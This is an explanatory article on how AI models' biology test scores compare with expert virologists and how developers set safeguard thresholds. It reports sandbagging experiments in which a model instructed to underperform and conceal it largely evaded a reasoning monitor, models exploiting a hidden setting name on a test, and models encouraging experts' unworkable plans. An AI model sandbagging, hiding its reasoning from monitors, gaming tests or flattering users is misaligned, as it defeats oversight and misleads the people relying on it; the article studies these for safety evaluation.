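It is important to draw the questions once for everybody. If the model's wins depend on a few lucky questions that several virologists share, those wins will disappear together in the rounds that leave those questions out, which correctly widens the interval.

The uncertainty in the comparison comes from both the choice of questions and the choice of experts, so resampling only one understates it. The choice of questions alone gives o3's score of 43.8% a margin of about 5 points either way, or 38% to 49%. If the virologists' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, which is a guess, the choice of virologists gives their average a margin of about 4 points either way, or 18% to 26%. The bottom of o3's range is 12 points above the top of theirs, so the conclusion that o3 beat the average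 virologist is safe.

Smaller tests have wider margins of error. On the 101 text-only VCT questions, a model scoring 44% has a margin of nearly 10 points either way, almost double the margin on the full test.

Resampling fails when a model outscores everyone. If the model clearly won all 36 comparisons, nearly every resampled study would also have 36 wins, and the range would be 100% to 100%. The coin-toss method gives a more sensible lower limit of about 90%. So even GPT-5.6 Sol's win over every virologist tested on VCT is compatible with one virologist in ten being better than the model.

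Neither method can correct for bias in who agreed to take part.

### Which expert score to compare with

SecureBio publishes a dashboard of its test results, covering more than three years and nine companies, and concludes from it that leading models have surpassed human-expert baselines. The strength of that claim depends on which summary of the experts' scores is used as the baseline. For example, ten experts might score 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 45% on a test.

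| Summary figure | Score | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22% | A few very high or very low scores |
| Median | 20% | The one or two people in the middle of a small group |
| Average of the top half | 32% | Luck, because some people are in the top half by chance |
| 80th percentile | 30% | The formula, and the two or three people near the top |
| Best individual | 45% | One person's luck, and the number of people tested |

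A model that scores 28% is above the experts by the first two figures and below them by the other three.

The mean and median are close in this example, but they can be far apart, as they were on ABC-Bench's DNA design task. When scores are that uneven, it's better to show all of them, which takes one line of a report for a dozen experts.

Zhang and colleagues report the average of the top half beside the mean for every group in their study, including the models. The top-half average gives readers some idea of what stronger or more careful people can do, and it is more stable than a high percentile because it uses half the group's scores.

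In a small group, a high percentile can depend heavily on the formula used to calculate it. In the ten-expert example, three common formulas for the 80th percentile give 30%, 32% and 38%, because the eighth and ninth scores are far apart and the formulas interpolate between them differently. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so the choice of formula could move its baseline by several points.

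The top individual's score is statistically the weakest of these figures, although it sounds the most impressive. Suppose 36 virologists all have the same skill, a 22% chance on every question, and each answers ten questions. The top scorer will typically get five right, or 50%. That "best expert's score" would reflect luck, and it would tend to rise if more people were tested. A model that beats it has met a demanding standard, but readers can't tell how demanding without knowing how many questions each person answered.

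### Experts together

People with a failed experiment usually ask more than one colleague, so an evaluator can reasonably compare the model with a group of experts. The evaluator can combine the experts' separate answers into a consensus baseline, or let them discuss the questions to get a team baseline.

Voting can raise scores considerably under all-or-nothing scoring. If each question had five independent statements and each virologist judged 74% of them correctly, one virologist would get 22% of questions right. A majority vote of three virologists on each statement would get 40%, and a vote of five would get 54%, almost matching GPT-6 Astra's 55.8%. Real virologists would gain less, because people with similar training share some misconceptions, and voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

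The voting method matters too. For its tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI took the most common complete answer, which suits ordinary multiple choice. This works badly for multi-select questions, because two virologists in the simplified picture would mark the same set of statements only about 9% of the time. With five people, there would often be no most common answer. Voting on each statement separately avoids this.

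Evaluators have mixed these methods before with little comment. Tedeschi and colleagues found that the human score for one SuperGLUE task, 80%, was the average of four people's results, while the score for another, 93.6%, came from a majority vote of five people on each question. Both figures appeared in the same row of the leaderboard, labeled as human performance. A system with the same accuracy on both tasks could beat the averaged score and fall short of the voted one.

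Each VCT answer key reflects what a few virologists agreed on, so scoring well depends on finding the expert consensus. Individual virologists were worse at this than SecureBio had expected, and leading models were surprisingly good. SecureBio's interpretation is that models have learned the views of many experts from their training text, and that their answers work like "the wisdom of the crowd". If so, group baselines are especially relevant to VCT, because a group of virologists is a fairer comparison for a model than one virologist.

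Discussion could work better or worse than voting. If five virologists each have an independent 22% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 71% chance that at least one of them will be right. A team that always recognised a correct answer when a member had one would therefore score 71%, while a team that always followed its most confident member would score 22% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. Real teams presumably fall between the two, and only an experiment can show where.

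### The five virologist teams

SecureBio ran such an experiment in 2025 with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict future events. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, seems to have paid for at least some of it. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a $37,000 grant, awarded in March 2025, to measure how experts perform on VCT when they work together.

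*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, first asked experts how much the risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise if AI models could match a top team of virologists. The answer was worrying enough that the researchers then measured a top team's performance as a baseline. The Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, explains that the baseline was the best of five teams and reports that o3 could already match it as of April 2025.

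The summary doesn't give the winning team's score or the team size. If the teams answered the whole test, the winner must have scored around o3's 43.8%, about double the average individual's score. This is plausible because three virologists voting would score close to that in the simplified picture.

But the teams may well have answered only part of the test. At the $41 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid their experts, $37,000 would pay for about 900 hours. Five teams of three people, spending 15 minutes on each of 322 questions, would need more than 1,200 hours. This is only a guess, since there may have been other funding, or the teams may have been smaller or faster.

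Using the best score from five teams as the standard biases it upward, which makes it slightly harder for a model to reach. If five equally good teams each had a true score of 40% and answered 100 questions, the highest score would average about 46% through luck alone. A second set of five teams, recruited in the same way, could easily produce a top score several points higher or lower.

The o3 result seems inconsistent with a May 2026 Hindustan Times report that described models scoring 55% to 61% as "on a par" with teams of top human virologists. If o3 matched the best team with a score of 43.8%, models that score at least 11 points more should be clearly ahead of that team.

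This may just be loose wording. A journalist could use "on a par" for models that had reached the teams' level some time ago, and the researchers' wording varies too. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that o3 can "match" the top virologists, but the question in its chart is when AI will "outperform" the top team.

The other likely explanation is that the teams' questions were easier than the test as a whole. If the best team scored 58% on its questions and o3 scored about 58% on the same questions while getting 43.8% overall, then o3 did match the team in April 2025. Comparing the team's 58% with newer models' full-test scores of 55% to 61% would then wrongly suggest that they are about equal to the team, because the newer models would probably score much higher than 58% on the teams' questions. Comparing o3's full-test score with virologists' scores in their specialities involves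 the same mismatch, but in the opposite direction.

Under both explanations, the newest models score above the best of the five teams. The main reason for caution is noise. If the best team scored 44% on 100 questions, its margin of error would be about 10 points either way, and the top of its range would be just below Astra's 55.8%. With 50 questions, the margin would be about 14 points, and Astra's score would fall within the range. An evaluator could easily resolve most of this uncertainty by running a current model on exactly the questions the teams answered and publishing its score alongside those of all five teams.

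## Turning an expert baseline into a threshold for safeguards

A threshold is a test result that a developer fixes as the point at which it must add safeguards or investigate further, and an expert baseline is an obvious place to set one. A score below the baseline can serve as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability (rule-out evidence), and a score above it can serve as evidence that the model has one (rule-in evidence).

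A threshold is usually much better for one of two purposes, ruling out danger or confirming it, than for the other. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could help an amateur do serious harm. Suppose also that 90% of models with that ability would outscore the average expert, and so would half of the models without it, because causing harm takes more than answering questions. If the new model scores below the expert average, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 5%. If it scores above, the chance rises only to about 31%.

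These figures are invented, but Ho and Berg take the same view of real biology tests. They think a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a strong score is highly ambiguous.

If the developer raises the threshold to the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, 70% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones would beat it. A model above that threshold has a 37% chance of being dangerous, and a model below it has a 10% chance. Compared with the lower threshold, a score above this one is slightly stronger evidence of danger, but a model below it is twice as likely to be dangerous. It would make sense to use a low threshold for declaring models safe and a higher one for adding safeguards, and to require an investigation of any model that scores between them.

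### The danger below the expert score

Experts can already do the dangerous work, so a model doesn't have to beat them to be a problem. On VCT, OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, its estimate of how an expert at the 80th percentile would score. OpenAI got this number by rounding up 30.8%, the score of the virologist at the 78th percentile. About 28 of the 36 virologists scored no higher than that, so they would fall below the threshold. A model that scored 30% would too, although novices with only the web scored 5.1% in Zhang and colleagues' study.

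Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-author make roughly this complaint in AI Frontiers about thresholds set so high that capable virologists would fall below them. They argue that the few hundred virologists from top programmes haven't wanted to start a pandemic, but hundreds of millions of people use AI models. A model that knew only as much as a mediocre virologist would therefore still matter a great deal.

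They also point out that safeguards take months to build, because a developer has to decide which questions the model should refuse, collect examples, train the model and test its filters. A threshold should therefore trigger the work before models become dangerous:

threshold = dangerous score − (monthly gain × months needed for safeguards)

The leading VCT score rose about ten points in six months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33.6% in October 2024 to o3's 43.8% in April 2025. If 31% was the dangerous score and safeguards took six months, developers should have started work when a model reached about 21%, almost exactly the average virologist's score. Progress has since slowed to roughly a point a month, so by the same calculation the threshold for starting work would now be about five points below the dangerous score.

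A model can also score below the experts even when it has their knowledge. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* tested both the release version and a version that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible. On a biology test with written answers, the release version scored zero because it refused to respond, while the modified version beat the expert baseline. A developer that relied on the first score would have ruled out a capability that someone able to pay for more training could restore.

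A model might score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor to do this, both models' scores on WMDP fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which is still above the experts' 60%. But a similar drop of 16 points on TroubleshootingBench would take Astra from 48% to about 32%, below OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, software that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes on WMDP, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it does mean that a low score is weak evidence for ruling out a dangerous capability unless the evaluator has some reason to think the model was trying.

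### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI's system card for Astra doesn't explain why the company chose the 80th percentile over the average, but there are decent arguments for setting a threshold well above the average expert's score.

One reason to set the threshold above the expert score is that a novice won't get everything a model knows out of it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using AI scored 25.3% on MBCT, about half the 49.2% that the models scored alone. If that ratio held for stronger models, a model would have to score about 63% alone before novices using it could match the experts' 32.5%. On HPCT, however, novices using AI did as well as the models alone, so a model would only have to match the expert score. A developer that wants a higher threshold for this reason should therefore measure the gap between the model alone and novices using it on its own test, preferably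 with its own model.

The other main argument is that false alarms hinder legitimate work. Safeguards make a model refuse questions, and most people who ask about viruses have good reasons. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. A virologist who asked such questions at work would find these refusals frustrating. In October 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a version that refuses less, for organisations it has approved.

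Vetting of this kind weakens the argument from false alarms. If legitimate researchers can apply for a version with fewer restrictions, a low threshold means some paperwork and delay for them, not the loss of the tool. The AI Frontiers commentary had proposed such a system, with strict filters for the public and a vetting process for researchers. But a small laboratory without a compliance department may not get through the vetting, so a low threshold could still keep some legitimate researchers from using the tool.

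### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI's safety policy classes a model as High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The policy requires safeguards at that level. Test scores alone don't decide the classification, which is why OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative".

In April 2025, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for o3 and concluded that it didn't reach High. SecureBio published VCT the same month, and o3 outscored 34 of 36 virologists on it. o3's score of 43.8% is far above the 31% that OpenAI now uses. The decision is defensible if the question was what a novice could do with o3, and OpenAI said at the time that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. But o3's case shows that a model can beat almost every expert on the most relevant public test without triggering safeguards.

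Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines a model from o3's family with research tools and a web browser. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry and activate the corresponding safeguards.

In August 2025 OpenAI used the expert baseline as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss. It confirmed that the default version of the larger model didn't reach its indicative thresholds for High capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also tested a version deliberately made dangerous. The researchers sensibly used the expert baseline to decide where to focus their training. The model was furthest from the baseline at debugging protocols, so they had o3 plant errors in published protocols and trained the model to find them. It still fell short of the experts.

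The paper's other main comparison was with o3, which the modified gpt-oss beat by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and trailed on the others. The argument was that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. Any error in that judgement would carry over to gpt-oss. On SecureBio's four knowledge tests, which include VCT, the modified model scored about as well as o3 on average, so it was presumably near or above expert level on at least one of them.

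TroubleshootingBench also appeared that month. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets the benchmark's threshold at 36.4% and reports that every model scored below it, with o3 scoring highest. Thirteen months later, Astra scored 48.4%.

The table shows OpenAI's four thresholds for High, together with Astra's scores.

| Test | Human reference | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
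|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short answer | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests and treats it as High as a precaution, but says further laboratory studies with human participants may change this conclusion. Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra would be above the threshold on only two. The card doesn't specify how many a High classification requires. If OpenAI had required all four, Astra wouldn't have counted as High, because it wasn't above the threshold on ProtocolQA.

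GPT-Rosalind-6 offers a rare check on the refusal adjustment because it has the same weights as Astra and differs mainly in what it refuses. According to Infobae, it scored 78.3% on the tacit-knowledge test, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. On a 60-question test, 78.3% is 47 correct answers, one short of the 80% threshold. Astra's adjusted score of 90.0% therefore probably overstated its knowledge, and its raw score of 63.3% understated it by more. Both models seem to have about as much of the tested knowledge as the expert consensus, and whether they are above or below it depends on one question.

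OpenAI also classified GPT-Rosalind-6 as High. An organisation that wants access must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use, and control over who can log in. Qualified people must review the model's output before it informs experiments or important decisions.

The VCT threshold also compares a model's score on the whole test with virologists' scores in their own specialities. By that method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%, would be above the 80th-percentile expert. Compared with each virologist on the same questions, it outperformed 75% of them. The difference is small here, but it could determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it.

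### Anthropic and the others

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not concluded that the model could give this help, but it found that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg) and called the step precautionary and provisional.

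Anthropic's approach required safeguards unless the model was shown to lack the capability, and an unclear result was enough to trigger them. OpenAI also calls its High classification precautionary, so in practice both companies acted because they couldn't rule out the capability. This is probably the best use of an expert baseline, because beating the experts removes one of the main reasons to think a model isn't dangerous, though it doesn't prove that the model is.

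One of Anthropic's numerical thresholds compared novices using the model with novices using only the internet, rather than with experts. The trial tested how well they could plan to acquire a biological weapon, and a fivefold or greater improvement with the model would have meant significant additional risk. Participants without the model scored 25%, so, as Ho and Berg noticed, those with it would have needed to score at least 125%. If scores couldn't exceed 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg allow that the scale might have gone higher, because Anthropic didn't publish its range.

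Claude Opus 4 improved scores 2.53-fold, which would put them at about 63%. Anthropic considered this low enough to keep risk acceptable but too high to rule out the need for ASL-3. A threshold expressed as a multiple depends on how well the unaided group scores. If that group had scored 10%, a fivefold improvement would have meant 50%, and the same 63% would have exceeded the threshold. Setting the threshold as a score, calibrated with people who could do the real work, would avoid this problem.

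Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed less by June 2025. Ho and Berg found that about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations were automatically graded question sets, compared with half of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. They considered the testing of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 less comprehensive than that of OpenAI's o3. Even so, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) chose Google's report as one of three reports with some of the most detailed documentation. Meta had used novices as the reference group for Llama 3. It compared attack plans that people wrote with and without the model, and found no significant improvement for people with no formal training or for those with some. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI had not said whether it ran biological evaluations at all.

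Some developers use experts as their standard without saying how close a model may come to them before safeguards are needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes a policy that promises to test models on questions about biological weapons "relative to expert ability". The policy gives no number that would trigger safeguards, and the graders gave it 10% for how well it quantified its thresholds. The company can therefore decide, after seeing the results, whether 90% of the expert score is close enough to require safeguards. No law seems to specify which experts developers should use, or how far above or below them a threshold should be, so each company decides.

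### After the model passes

Once a model has crossed the threshold, the evaluator needs to know whether the safeguards work, which a comparison with experts cannot show. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model that succeeded GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's flagship in November. The model unsurprisingly scored about 61% on VCT, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. More importantly, SecureBio tested how it responded to requests for help evading the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. With its external filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

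Developers still want to know how far a model outperforms the experts. They can't learn much about that from ordinary expert baselines, but they have several replacements for them.

Harder questions are the most direct option. SecureBio now runs VCT-v2, which it describes as more resistant to shortcuts, alongside the original. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both, which is mildly reassuring about the first version, since a model that relied on shortcuts should have done worse on the second. Results are less clear on World Class Bio, the test of very rare knowledge. OpenAI reported 61.6% for Astra and 67.6% for its predecessor, then lowered Astra's score to 59.2% because, as Infobae reports, SecureBio had tested Astra with web search on and the other models with it off.

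Another option is to compare the model with what experts have already published. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, a model rebuilds AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them, and its score is a percentage of the performance the original scientists reported. Astra's version without biological safeguards reached 83%. The equivalent version of GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. This provides an expert baseline without recruitment, and the experts spent far longer on their work than 30 minutes a question. However, the test measures skill in computational biology and provides little evidence of whether a model could help a novice with lab work.

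A team baseline is harder to pass than an individual one. The best-of-five result from the Forecasting Research Institute also comes with an estimate of how much risk would rise if AI models matched it, which most thresholds lack. In the Institute's survey, the median biology expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models could match a top team on VCT. Skilled forecasters gave a smaller rise, from 0.38% to 0.7%. A developer could use such estimates to choose a threshold by deciding how much extra risk it is willing to cause. According to the Institute, o3 matched the best team a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology.

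Human trials are the most direct measure of what worries developers, but they are slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. A laboratory trial that takes several months would end after the model it tested had been replaced. The trial can still show how much a model with a given test score helps novices, and developers can use that to correct how they interpret the scores of later models.

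For its highest level, OpenAI has mostly stopped using human scores. It classes a model as Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. This level concerns what experts could do with AI, and beating an expert at questions doesn't show that a model would improve the expert's work. In OpenAI's four tests, models predict the results of real experiments, many of them unpublished. In one, a model studies about half of the measured mutations in a human protein and predicts how the rest affect the protein's function. The threshold is a score of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40, and it also missed the thresholds on the other three tests.

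OpenAI set most of these thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The experts gave opinions about what score would matter, but nobody reported how well they would do themselves. For three of the four tests, OpenAI acknowledges that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". An opinion survey avoids one problem with testing people, who may be so bad at predicting hundreds of measurements by hand that any decent software would beat them. But an expert's guess about what score is dangerous is much weaker evidence than a virologist's actual score. The surveyed experts have never seen a model at that level do anything dangerous, so they have little to check their guesses against.

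The system card for the newer model separates its tests for High and Critical from "additional informational assessments". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes some of the card's exploratory tests, including one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics and has the model estimate how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. An evaluator could get an expert baseline quite cheaply by giving other biologists the same 21 cases.

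### Moving the goalposts

A critic could argue from this history that when models pass a test, the company announces that it has become too easy and writes a harder one, which models fail. In 2023, most models scored below the experts on public biology tests, and developers could cite that as reassurance. Now that models score above them, developers tend to say that such tests never showed much about real danger.

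OpenAI may retire the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, two of the three tests it counts Astra as having passed. If it dropped them and added nothing, Astra would be above the threshold on one test out of two instead of three out of four, and the case for treating it as High would look weaker even though the model hadn't changed. It is odd to call TroubleshootingBench nearly saturated when Astra scores 48.4% on it. Many of its answers may be debatable, so that no model can score much higher, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

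Saturated tests are useless for some purposes. A developer can't use VCT to determine whether GPT-6.2 Astra is much more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra, because their scores differ by about three points and both are far above those of almost every virologist. Ho and Berg, who are critical of the companies' evaluations, conclude that reducing the uncertainty may require harder evaluations.

Both can be right, because a test that a model has passed is still a reason for safeguards even if nobody runs it again. So far OpenAI has behaved as if it accepts this. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists all four High tests, eight weeks after the company said that it might retire two of them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the newest models did slightly worse than before on the tests for High, and that OpenAI still classed them as High. OpenAI could have used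 the lower scores as an excuse to relax its safeguards.

The charge is stronger for thresholds that no model has reached, since nobody outside the company can tell whether it would act. OpenAI retired two of its three older Critical tests before any model had passed them, though it had reasonable grounds. On one, some models had used the name of a hidden setting, which included the words "single_true", to work out how many correct answers to expect. On the other, the answer key came from another AI system's predictions, not from real experiments. But the replacement thresholds are preliminary and OpenAI expects to change them, so it could change the 0.60 threshold as a model approaches it. Developers could avoid the suspicion by publishing each threshold, with a date and the reasons for it, before testing a model that might cross it. If they later raise it, they could also publish what the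 old threshold would have required.

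## What a score above the experts shows about risk

GPT-6 Astra scores more than twice as high as the average virologist on VCT. To conclude from this that the model makes a biological attack more likely, someone has to accept four claims:

1. The model answers the test questions better than experts do.
2. It would answer a malicious user's questions about as well.
3. The user could act on the answers.
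4. A lack of expertise was what had held such users back.

VCT measures only whether a model answers better than experts, and there is now little doubt that the leading models do. Disagreements about AI and biological weapons are mostly about the other three claims.

Ho and Berg consider a low score reassuring and a high score ambiguous because this argument needs all four claims to hold. If a model plainly lacks the knowledge, the argument fails regardless of the other three claims. A high score leaves those three open. Someone who gives each of them a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, should put the chance that the whole argument holds at about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). At 90% for each claim the chance would be 73%, and at 30% it would be under 3%. Two people can therefore agree about a model's score while their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than 20.

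Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that existing tests didn't give strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 safeguards. These conclusions are consistent, because a 22% chance wouldn't count as strong evidence but would still be much too high to ignore when the possible harm is an epidemic.

Even a low score is only partly reassuring. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes scores as typically lower bounds on what a model can do, since a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of it than a standard test run does.

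### Whether a malicious user would get the same answers

A model that can explain why an experiment failed can explain it to anyone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using AI models outscored the experts on VCT. But those novices were given questions that a virologist had already worded.

The invented baking question shows how much help the wording gives. A beginner with one flat dough wouldn't have made the second dough that rules out two of the false statements, and might not think to mention that the water was boiling. The person who wrote the question had already done the hardest part of the troubleshooting by working out which facts mattered.

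OpenAI seems to have a similar concern. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built around images selected for scientific papers may miss.

Users also have to recognise bad advice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Cold War weapons programmes, told the Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when the help is wrong. The newspaper also reports that in Anthropic's tests, its models helped biologists with PhDs work much faster and write better plans than colleagues who had only the web, yet every plan contained errors that would have made it fail. When the experts proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged them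 and elaborated on it. VCT can't detect this behaviour, because its questions don't come from a user attached to a bad idea.

Safeguards also weaken this claim. A malicious user of a company's product has to get past its filters, and a high score doesn't measure how hard that is. Getting past the safeguards may not be very hard if anyone can download the model's weights.

### Physical skill

Sceptics have long objected that laboratory work depends on skills nobody can learn from text, such as handling small volumes accurately or telling healthy cells from sick ones by eye. Ho and Berg call these skills somatic tacit knowledge and agree that written tests don't measure them. They think the objection is somewhat overstated, because virologists discussing the risks don't rank physical skill above other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge is also judgement, which models can put into words.

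In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before, and that these skills take very different amounts of time to learn. The table gives their estimates, and the last column, added here, shows whether VCT tests the skill.

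| Skill | Time for a beginner to learn it | Does VCT test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | No |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | No |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Partly |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Partly |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | Yes |

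If these estimates are right, models are strongest at what takes people longest to learn, and people can learn the rest comparatively quickly. The objection about physical skill would then be much weaker than it sounds. Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biology, as evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics.

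Unlike students on degree courses, though, the people who worry developers most may not have teachers. The time estimates also come from SecureBio scientists' combined experience of about 60 years, not from timing beginners. SecureBio makes VCT, so it has some interest in concluding that troubleshooting is what matters. The article does concede that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices.

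### Laboratories and materials

Someone with the knowledge and skill for an attack could still lack a place to work. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued for scepticism about the risk in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published before VCT came out. They described an attack as a chain of stages. Finding information is usually an early stage, and the later ones need materials, training and well-equipped laboratories. They reviewed two studies from 2024, with 45 and 100 participants, that compared people using AI models with people using only the web. Neither found that the models significantly improved people's plans for an attack. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so their results are a poor guide to current models, but the later stages have the same requirements whichever model people use.

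Ho and Berg take up the same objection, quoting virology experts who say that the necessary laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. They write that a worried person could reply that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories, or that an attacker may not need one. The first reply is stronger, but it shifts the worry to the people who already have access. Most of them have some training, so we learn little about them by comparing a model with an unaided amateur.

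The need for laboratory infrastructure would probably reduce the added risk without removing it. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. Suppose that one person in a million would want to cause an epidemic, and that AI models gave the necessary knowledge to another three million people. If 95% of those newcomers couldn't get into a laboratory, 150,000 still could, and the pool of capable people would grow from 30,000 to 180,000. The expected number of would-be attackers among them would rise from 0.03 to 0.18. The figures for willingness and access are invented, and trained people may be more or less willing than others, but the example shows how risk can grow even when an obstacle stops most people.

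The calculation assumes that models really can supply the missing expertise, which researchers can test only by putting people in a laboratory.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind between June and August 2025. It reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the web alone or the web plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters off. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus. They had goals, equipment and harmless materials, but no instructions.

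Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the web (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant. One of the models was o3, so a model can outscore nearly every virologist on VCT while novices using it complete the tasks no more often than people searching the web.

However, the trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. They succeeded at keeping cells alive in culture 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. When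 the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models raised novices' VCT scores more than fivefold, while the top of the practical trial's interval is about half that. Gains on written tests therefore look like a poor guide to the size of practical gains. How the trial's participants used the models may explain part of the gap. Two-thirds of VCT's questions include an image, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image in eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

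The trial gives mixed support to the objection about physical skill. So few people met the standard for measuring liquids at first that the researchers relaxed the rule for moving on to the next task. Yet more than half of the web-only group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because learning it normally takes a mentor. Five people also completed the core tasks without AI or a teacher, so a lack of expertise can't be an absolute barrier. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, and half of all participants were studying biological subjects, so the group wasn't typical of the public.

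The trial had no expert group, so it can't show how much of the gap between novices and virologists the AI users closed. Nobody knows what share of virologists would have finished in eight weeks under the same rules. The novices' 5% would look negligible if 95% of virologists had finished, but a little more serious if tight deadlines and missing instructions had held the virologists to 40%. Having a dozen experts do the same tasks would make the result much easier to interpret.

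Ho and Berg had expected laboratory trials to be hard to interpret. A trial can overstate the danger by giving participants a laboratory, as this one did, when a real attacker would have to build one. It can also understate the danger, because a determined attacker would have more than eight weeks and more motivation than a paid volunteer.

### Why the models didn't help more

A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, November 2026), suggests that the models' advice was a bigger problem than the novices' manual skills. One task it examined began with a choice of materials. Participants could make this choice entirely at a computer, so a good model should have been able to make it for them.

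The original paper counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who got that far as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded at the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right one. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials and four more had used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the 56.

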